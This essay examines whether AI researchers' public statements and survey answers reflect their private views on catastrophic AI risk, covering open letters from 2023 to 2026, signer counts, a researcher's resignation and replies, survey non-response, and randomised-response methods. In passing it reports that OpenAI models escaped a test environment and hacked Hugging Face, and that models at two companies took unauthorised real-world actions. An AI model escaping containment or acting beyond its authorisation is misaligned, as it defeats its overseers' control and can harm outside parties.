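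Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally invited the heads of all the leading US companies to sign, and none did. He attributes this mainly to a real disagreement among people who worry about superintelligence. Some think it is inevitable and that their own company or country had better build it first, while others think nobody should be racing to build it. Both groups could accept the 2023 sentence on extinction, but only the second could accept the 2025 statement.

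Tegmark also reports that an employee of a top company told him he would sign if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. That is a direct report of private agreement, but it concerns one unnamed person and comes from Tegmark, who was asking for signatures.

Others objected to the proposal itself. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Nine months later Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

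The organisers of a smaller statement recorded why people refused to sign a ban they agreed with. They had approached researchers in AI safety, most of them outside the leading companies. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post that a writer called Ishual helped to write, lists the replies:

- Some disliked the wording. They found a term ambiguous, wanted their own main concern included, or would have put the point more precisely.
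- Some had doubts about the ban. They wouldn't support a permanent one, or wanted the text to say how governments would lift it.
- Some thought that policy needed more deliberation than a statement of fact, or that they weren't really experts.
- Some wanted to save the safety community's "limited political capital" for a better moment, such as after a catastrophe.
- Some didn't want to put themselves forward.

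Only the last reply clearly concerns exposure. The post doesn't include a count of how many people gave each reason, and a researcher may find it easier to criticise a sentence than to admit fear. Still, the replies closely resemble those of the physicists of 1945. One reader commented that the organisers should have asked researchers what they would sign before writing anything.

### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

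In February 2026, some employees of the leading AI companies published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter about military uses of AI. In July, employees of these companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of "a real risk" that automated AI research will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to help develop tools that would give society "the option to buy time".

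The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan made clear in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Yet ABC30 ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anyone who saw only that headline would have thought the signers were more alarmed than their statement suggested.

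Three signers from OpenAI endorsed the same request while holding different views on restricting AI development. Leo Gao wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent, while a third signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

The signers included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the senior names at the launch. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the company endorsed the statement, so his absence can't mean that he opposed it. Two weeks before the launch, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body to test new models, according to Axios' *AI's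 manifesto war* (2026), and he may have preferred his own plan.

| | Six-month pause, 2023 | Extinction risk, 2023 | Prohibition, 2025 | Tools for pacing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | No | Not among senior signers; company endorsed it |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | No | Not among senior signers |

None of the three signed either of the statements that would have restricted their companies straight away.

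### Counting the July signers

The 867 named and 267 unnamed signers on akrolsmir's copy of the list from 28 July add up to the 1,134 that Stan reported. Of these, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. A few of the 867 named signers gave only one name, and one appears as Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee. He says that he signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

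Unnamed signers came from all four of the largest companies, including the two that had endorsed the statement. An Anthropic employee had little reason to fear punishment for signing the same text as the company's chief executive. Some unnamed signers may have worried about strangers, future employers or a change in company policy, and others may have wanted privacy.

Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who had signed by that evening, which thezvi reproduces, differ a good deal between companies.

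| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Company endorsed the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No |

The figures don't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's or five times as worried as Google DeepMind's.

LinkedIn profiles give a poor count of employees because some people never create one and others still list an old employer. Counting only researchers would mean removing recruiters and salespeople from both the signers and the totals, but many signers gave no job title. The Google figure is also uncertain because the statement's website lists people under "Google" as a whole, and at least one signer works for Google Cloud. If a third of the 199 worked outside DeepMind, DeepMind's share would fall to 1.3 per cent.

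Trask counted the signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could have counted people twice if they also left a comment. That made little difference, since akrolsmir's figures from the same day were 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 per cent. The date of the count matters more because signatures kept arriving. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison, so the first evening's figures missed at least one signer in seven.

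Nobody has published how many employees received the statement before its launch. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If they had reached only 2,000 of Anthropic's staff, the 546 signatures would have come from 27 per cent of those asked.

Company endorsement and senior signers make signing safer, which should bring out more of those who agree, but they could also persuade employees who don't much care about the issue to sign out of loyalty. The three companies come in the order we would expect if endorsement mattered, with Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, first, OpenAI, which endorsed the text, second, and Google DeepMind last. The order would be the same if Anthropic simply attracted more people who worry about AI. Pressure to sign can't have been very strong at a company where nine in ten employees hadn't signed by the first evening. By contrast,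 more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter supporting Altman in November 2023, when some staff reported pressure.

### Was the wording too mild?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, criticised *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause. He was glad it existed but called it "a far cry from real candor". Mowshowitz reproduced the criticism and answered it.

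The statement begins by saying that AI could create a much better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares compared this sentence to engineers announcing that a new bridge could improve commutes while disagreeing about whether its chance of collapse was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. Mowshowitz also wished the sentence were stronger.

They disagreed more over the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signers would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because people with either worry could sign. Soares also thought that "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound manageable, and that neither would restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that such measures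 were necessary even if they weren't enough.

Soares proposed saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this wording, but believed that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. The two largely agree about the danger but differ over whether experts should sign a vague sentence that a thousand colleagues can accept or a blunt one that perhaps a few dozen can.

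Neither knows how many people would have declined to sign the blunter sentence. The prohibition statement offers a rough comparison. It had 15 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the first day's list for July's *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,054 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 70 times as many. Wording must explain some of that difference. But *Pacing the Frontier* also came from colleagues rather than an outside campaign, had the support of two employers, accepted unnamed signatures and followed an alarming incident.

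If Soares is right about what many signers believe, the statement made expert opinion look calmer than it is. CNN's headline made the signers look more alarmed than they were, at least about what they wanted done. A reader of both would learn little about how likely the signers thought a catastrophe was.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, but that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he had heard the same people express fear in private.

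Several employees agreed with him in public within a day. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces their posts with the times.

| Time after Coxon's post | Employee | Replying to | What they wrote (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 23 min | Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Coxon | Coxon is right; the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% |
| 4 h 38 min | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Hubinger | Unsure about extinction, but humanity will be "quite lucky" to avoid every bad outcome |
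| 16 h 11 min | Anna Wang, Anthropic | Coxon | This is "a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| 21 h 20 min | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Another user | Would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This supports Coxon's account of what senior people think, though it doesn't show that they tell the press something different. Nobody has released private messages that would allow a comparison like the one for the virologists. Executives did have a reason to sound calm, since both companies were preparing to go public. They may also have wanted to protect their credibility, as Brysse and colleagues think climate scientists do. But Altman, Hassabis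 and Amodei had all signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, so any understatement would have been about how likely or how close they thought the danger was.

The replies look like the start of a cascade. Hubinger spoke soon after Coxon, and Wolfe replied to Hubinger rather than to Coxon. Coxon had also shown that he wasn't speaking for money. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested.

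A cascade in Kuran's sense needs people who were previously silent, but Coxon, Hubinger and Wolfe had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name six weeks earlier. In September they spoke more bluntly, and Hubinger gave a probability, which the July text had left out. The first person to reply studies how AI could go wrong for a living, so he had less to lose by saying so than a salesperson would. The wave was also small. Even 50 people replying this way would be only 0.3 per cent of the roughly 16,000 who list Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn.

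Other explanations fit some of the same facts:

Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently taken unauthorised actions in the real world, and both companies had paused some training to investigate. Some people may therefore have become more worried rather than more candid. Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, did change his mind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. But the main incidents had been public for weeks, so they don't explain why several employees spoke within the same day.

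Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a warning about loss of control in July, so their staff could reasonably expect to issue another without being punished, particularly if, like Hubinger, they added that Anthropic was trying its best. Wang and Marks both stressed that they were writing in a personal capacity, which suggests they still saw some need for care. If the companies' permission was what mattered, employees would have been willing to speak before Coxon did, and his post only prompted them.

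Zeteo found nine people who agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put that number in its headline. It wasn't looking for employees who read Coxon's post and thought it exaggerated, or for the thousands who didn't reply. Zeteo could have published a similar article whether 5 or 95 per cent of staff agreed with him.

Coxon's post clearly set off the replies, and the July endorsements probably made them safer to write. The incidents had also given people more to worry about. These causes could explain the replies even if no large group had been hiding its views, although Wang's remark about her peers suggests that more people agreed than spoke. A growing series of statements from staff in less protected jobs, or from companies that hadn't endorsed the July text, would have been stronger evidence of a cascade.

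### Unnamed employees and open sceptics

In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who would not be named for *AI employees sound alarm*. The sources, who were familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back" even to its own disadvantage.

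Anonymity protects people who speak to a reporter from retaliation by their employer, and they had more reason to want that protection after OpenAI's dismissals that autumn. Their answers may therefore be franker than a signed statement. But "many employees" is vague, and two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, can't establish a number. Alarmed people also have more reason to contact a journalist than contented people do.

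Several of the unnamed sources told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, whereas Marks had written in September that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if Marks was thinking mainly of senior researchers. Otherwise, one of these accounts is wrong, and outsiders can't tell which.

Some people rejected the warnings openly. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's claim as a "doom loop". Mowshowitz describes critics of *Pacing the Frontier* who saw even preparations for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny, or attributed them to the companies' desire for profit. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had taken a different approach to AI's dangers in July. In a letter that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta also signed, he argued that freely available models give defenders better tools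 against attack.

Doubters inside the AI companies are harder to find. None of the four statements expressed their view, so they had nothing to sign. That September, an Anthropic employee who wanted to call Coxon's fears exaggerated would have had to contradict the head of alignment science in front of millions of readers.

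## What surveys of AI researchers find when names are withheld

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. A survey can record views that a list of signatures misses, including the view that the danger is exaggerated. Because the results appear as totals, nobody has to defend an answer to an employer.

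This majority combines people who want slower progress with people who want none, so it doesn't correspond to the supporters of any one public statement. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, while *Pacing the Frontier* called only for the tools to slow down later. A researcher who wants somewhat slower progress could refuse to sign either.

Opinion may have moved since the summer of 2024, when a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten said no and 29 per cent said yes, Tech Brew (2025) reported. If everyone who wanted a slowdown said no, at most about 40 per cent wanted one then. A majority for a slowdown in 2026 could reflect a real change of mind after that year's incidents at AI companies, or the two surveys could have reached different kinds of researcher.

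### What the earlier surveys asked

The UCL team published its full results in March 2026 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive since 2020 and emailed a random 99,516 of them. It analysed 4,260 replies, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations.

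The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three for each answer. About 126 people (3.4 per cent) mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and hype (5.1) were all more common.

The 3.4 per cent for existential risk depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate disempowerment category, which had 1 per cent. Alignment and control had 4 per cent, advanced AI 2 per cent and unspecified fears about safety 1.6 per cent. Together with existential risk, these categories total at most 12 per cent, and less if some answers fell into several of them. Even 12 per cent is a small minority, but it is more than three times the figure in the paper's abstract.

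Severin Field's 2025 survey asked about concern more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning for at least a year after graduating or had published a paper. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (10 per cent), 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Many respondents evidently thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe without having read much about how it might happen.

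The most widely quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent. It ran the survey again in 2024 and said the results were "coming soon", but papers published in 2026 still cite the 2023 figures.

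AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Other respondents were randomly assigned a version limited to the next 100 years or one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median for each version was 5 or 10 per cent.

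Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

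### How all the answers can be true

A researcher could give extinction a 5 per cent chance, name misinformation as her greatest worry and support a slowdown without contradicting herself. She may think misinformation is nearly certain and already under way, while extinction is unlikely and far off. So everyone in a field could put extinction at 5 per cent without anyone naming it as their greatest worry.

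Whether she supports a slowdown depends on more than the probability. Call the chance of extinction p and the fraction of that chance a slowdown would remove r. If L is the loss from extinction and C the cost of the delay, then on this risk alone she should support slowing down when

p × r × L > C

If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent and a slowdown would cut that risk by a tenth, the slowdown is worthwhile if extinction would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. Most people would say that it is. But another researcher who also puts the chance at 5 per cent may think that a slowdown would only let less careful developers catch up, leaving the risk the same or making it worse. That researcher should oppose a slowdown. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still want one to protect jobs.

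People overlook these differences when they summarise the surveys. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the UCL team, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey suggests that few researchers would put extinction first, which is useful for anyone who had assumed from the letters that researchers think of little else. It doesn't show how many are concerned about extinction, because respondents who wrote "misinformation" weren't also asked what they thought about extinction.

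A headline saying that the typical AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of human extinction goes beyond what survey respondents reported. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents may have been thinking more of disempowerment or other very bad outcomes than of literal extinction.

Other surveys point to concerns that may have little to do with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent considered an acceptable balance of risk and benefit a higher priority than directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the public, wanted more regulation. Someone could hold either view while thinking mainly of privacy or bias.

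### The dispute over framing and sponsors

The UCL team and AI Impacts have each criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk and hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

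AI Impacts replies that extinction was a small part of the survey. Half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction at all, and the main extinction question was near the end. Grace grants that such forecasts are unreliable but thinks they still matter. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, she says, and governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

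Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to please funders. Much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each to get a more representative sample. In 2022 she sent invitations under different logos, including the one for Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She didn't design this as a careful experiment, but the result makes it less likely that the sponsor's name was attracting a particular kind of respondent.

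The criticism about framing is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from AI Impacts' own results. Respondents asked only about extinction caused by a failure to control AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave 5 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet a difference of a few words doubled the median. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

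A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a larger effect. They first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. Grace replies that this is a single study, and that someone whose real estimate was tiny would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Although both points are fair, the 5 per cent is best read as "unlikely, but too likely to ignore", since respondents probably couldn't have justified choosing 5 over 2 or 10.

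The wording of the UCL question also influences the answers, because asking for one worry favours harms that people can already see. In its paper, the team criticises AI safety research for putting speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones. Each group found roughly what its critics would have expected. That doesn't make either result false, since both groups published their wording and readers can judge what it measures.

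They also disagree about response rates. Grace gives the UCL survey a rate of 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6, because they count responses differently. Of those invited, 7,595 people (7.6 per cent) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3 per cent) finished it and 4,260 (4.3 per cent) were included in the analysis. The 15 per cent rate for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question. About 14 per cent finished that survey, compared with about 5 per cent for UCL's. Both rates are low enough that the people who didn't answer can't be ignored.

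### What the silent majority of a survey might think

If 15 per cent of a field answers a survey and half of them agree with a statement, researchers known to agree make up 7.5 per cent of the field. The true share is

response rate × share of respondents who agree + (1 − response rate) × share of non-respondents who agree

If 15 per cent of the researchers invited to a survey reply and half of them agree with a statement, the true share who agree could, without further assumptions, be anywhere from 7.5 per cent (if no non-respondent agrees) to 92.5 per cent (if they all do). Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow that range if the response rate and the share of respondents who agree stayed the same.

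The table applies this to the three earlier surveys. The last column gives the share of non-respondents at which opinion among everyone invited would be evenly split.

| Finding | Share of those invited who answered | Respondents who agree | Possible range among all invited | Non-respondents needed for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 5% chance of extinction or similar (AI Impacts) | 15% | at least 55% | 8–93% | 49% |
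| Existential risk is the greatest worry (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4% | 3.4% | 0.1–96% | 52% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (Field) | 10% | 78% | 8–98% | 47% |

The ranges are almost equally useless, but the findings differ in the last column. For existential risk to be the greatest worry of half the people UCL invited, non-respondents would have to name it about 15 times as often as respondents did, which is hardly credible. Field's majority would disappear only if non-respondents were about 31 percentage points less likely to agree than respondents, which is possible but would be a large gap.

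Non-response could more easily change AI Impacts' median. Grace reports that the 45th-percentile answer was also 5 per cent, so at least 55 per cent of respondents gave that figure or more. If fewer than 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole field would drop below 5 per cent. It might drop only to 3 or 4 per cent, which would make little practical difference. Non-response could just as easily overturn a narrow majority for slowing or stopping AI. With a 15 per cent response rate and 55 per cent of respondents in favour, the majority would disappear if 49 per cent or fewer of the non-respondents agreed.

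Readers raised this problem as soon as the 2023 results came out. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk hadn't opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts narrows the range in several ways. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have declined because of the extinction questions. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent finished the survey, which they probably wouldn't have done if the subject had annoyed them. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety specialists can't have dominated the sample.

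Grace's best evidence that worried researchers didn't inflate the result comes from respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. Their median was also 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey because they feared the risk. Dismissive researchers could still have recognised the survey and refused to take part.

Grace's rough estimate, from a tiny informal poll, is that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks the figure is too high. If it is right, these people make up 8.5 per cent of the field. If all of them would have answered below 5 per cent, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share of the field giving 5 per cent or more is 0.915 × 55 per cent, or just over 50 per cent, which is barely enough to keep the median from falling below 5 per cent.

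Some groups replied less often than others, which biased the results in both directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 per cent of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the overall estimate. Adjusting for sex and education can't correct for differences of opinion between people who replied and people of the same sex and education who didn't.

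A better remedy is to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random and try much harder to get answers from them, perhaps by offering the larger payments that Grace suggests. If 70 per cent of them answered, 30 per cent of the original non-respondents would remain unrepresented, or about 26 per cent of the whole field. The possible range would shrink from 85 points to about 26, plus a few points for sampling error.

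Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question about existential risk from AI, adapted from an AI Impacts survey, and their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience weren't a sample of AI researchers, that their question had an extra qualification, and that AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. But much of the gap between the audience's answers and the survey's must come from self-selection, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and people who sign open letters select themselves in the same way.

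### Which way the distortion runs

The public could be unaware of concerns that researchers keep quiet because of their employers or stigma, or of doubts that safety-minded groups discourage them from voicing. It could also be overlooking a moderate majority that gets less attention than the people at either extreme. The evidence differs for academics, company staff and safety researchers.

The surveys cover university researchers best, and they show little sign of a large group secretly terrified of extinction. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Respondents could have answered differently without consequences. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, respondents estimated their colleagues' concern about catastrophe correctly on average, which also counts against widespread hidden alarm.

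The evidence for a quiet middle is much better. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both as high. Another 21 per cent were positive about AI, and just under 10 per cent were sceptical of it. The response rate was only 8 per cent, but the ambivalent group would be small among AI scientists overall only if non-respondents held very different views from respondents.

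A researcher with mixed views, such as someone who expects AI to do a lot of good but sees perhaps a one in twenty chance of disaster, may be silent in public only because nobody has asked. Reporters looking for a clear quote will find Yann LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton more useful. The public can therefore get a polarised picture of academic opinion even if every academic is candid.

Organisers add to this when they claim to speak for all experts. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign statement from November, begins "Experts agree" and warns about AI that can build its own successors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities, found that they disagreed about the risks, the timing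 and even whether such self-improvement is possible. The interviews show that experts don't all agree, though 25 are too few to establish how many hold each view.

The surveys don't show more concern among AI researchers in industry as a whole than among those in universities. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7 per cent of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4 per cent of university researchers. In AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia. But most firms that employ AI researchers don't work on frontier models, and a few hundred frontier researchers could hold quite different views without changing these results much.

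The evidence that staff at the frontier companies have concerns they don't voice publicly comes mainly from testimony like Jacob Coxon's. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, agreed with Coxon and said that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone". Evan Hubinger also backed Coxon, but added that the risk from present models was low.

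These people worked beside the colleagues they describe, and their accounts agree with one another and with what unnamed staff told Mills. Dismissals, unvested equity and vague rules about confidential information also give staff reasons to be careful. So the public record probably understates concern at the frontier companies, at least about how near and how likely a disaster is. The extent is unknown, because "many researchers" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Turner worked on how to prevent such a disaster, so he would have known more of the worried staff than of the others.

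The distortion at these companies could also be in the opposite direction, since doubters there have their own reasons to keep quiet. Comparing the two effects would require anonymous answers from all staff, including the engineers and salespeople who are rarely interviewed.

Among safety researchers, pressure to conform probably hides doubts about AI risk, but nobody has measured how much. The closest thing to a private record is a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, taken before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, five times the figure AI Impacts found among AI researchers in 2023.

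Judging by those answers, safety researchers don't seem to privately disbelieve their field's public message, although half the respondents put the chance of the danger at 25% or less, a lower estimate than some of the field's best-known figures give. The results also cover only people who agreed to share their answers publicly, which doubters had more reason than most to refuse. People who stop believing in the danger may also leave the field, or never join it, so even a perfectly anonymous survey of safety researchers would miss some of the doubt that working in the field produces.

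## Ways of asking that protect the person who answers

Most surveys leave names out of the results to protect the people who answer, but in a small field that may not hide them. Suppose an AI company has 150 safety researchers, and a survey asks for their team, seniority and sex. Five teams, three levels of seniority and two sexes make 30 combinations, so each fits five people on average, and some will fit only one. Anyone with the answers and a staff list could work out what that person said. Vickers and colleagues reduced this danger in their COVID-19 survey by recording only an institution and a broad field with each answer. But a survey that doesn't record people's teams can't show whether the safety team is more worried than the sales team.

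Promises of confidentiality can also fail. Researchers at Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors acting for the British authorities subpoenaed the recordings, and police in Northern Ireland eventually received some. An AI researcher who worries about being sued or dismissed could reasonably doubt a similar promise.

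Some methods don't rely on such a promise, because they make each answer ambiguous even to the person who collects it.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), the economist Stanley Warner proposed giving each respondent a spinner that the interviewer can't see. To use it on AI researchers, an interviewer could mark the spinner with two opposite statements, "I support a pause" and "I don't support a pause". The researcher spins it and says only whether the statement it lands on is true of them. A "yes" could come from a supporter who got the first statement or a non-supporter who got the second.

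The interviewer can still estimate how many people support a pause, because the chance of landing on each statement is known. Let p be the chance of the first statement and π the share of researchers who support a pause. The share who answer yes, λ, is then

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The first term counts supporters who got the first statement, and the second counts opponents who got the other one. Solving for π gives

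π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 46 per cent answer yes, the estimated share who support a pause is (0.46 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.4, or 40 per cent. If p were 0.5, about half of the respondents would say yes whatever they believed, and the answers would contain no information about their views.

The spinner makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is

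√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2p − 1)

With 1,000 people, that is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 6,500 people.

The protection is also partial. An employer who knew that 40 per cent of staff supported a pause, and somehow saw that one employee had answered "yes", could calculate a 61 per cent chance that the employee was a supporter. If the answer were "no", the chance would be 22 per cent. Lowering p to 0.6 would reduce the first figure to 50 per cent, but would double the standard error to 7.9 points.

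Whether the extra noise is worth it depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner compared the two methods by their mean square error, which combines random error with the bias caused by lying. The table shows his results for 1,000 respondents, a p of 0.7 and a minority group of 40 per cent, some of whom deny belonging to it. A ratio below 1 means randomised response has the smaller error.

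| Share of the minority who deny it when asked directly | Direct question's average estimate (%) | Error of randomised response ÷ error of direct question |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 2.44 |
| 10% | 36 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 28 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.04 |

The direct question is better when few people lie, but the spinner has a slight advantage once one in ten of the minority deny their view, and that advantage soon becomes large as more of them lie. Warner assumed that everyone tells the truth when they use the spinner, which he said only experiments could confirm.

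The method is least precise in small groups, where people most need protection. If all 150 safety researchers in the earlier example answered a direct question honestly, the result would have no sampling error. If they all used a spinner set at 0.7, it would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Surveying 5,000 employees from across the company would reduce the standard error from the spinner to less than 2 points, but the result would no longer describe the safety team.

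The crosswise model, introduced in 2008, replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent. Respondents see two statements, such as "I support a pause" and "My mother was born in January, February or March", and say only whether their answers to the two are the same (both true or both false) or different. Neither response looks like an admission of support. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so the researchers can use Warner's formula with 0.25 as p and the share who say "same" as λ.

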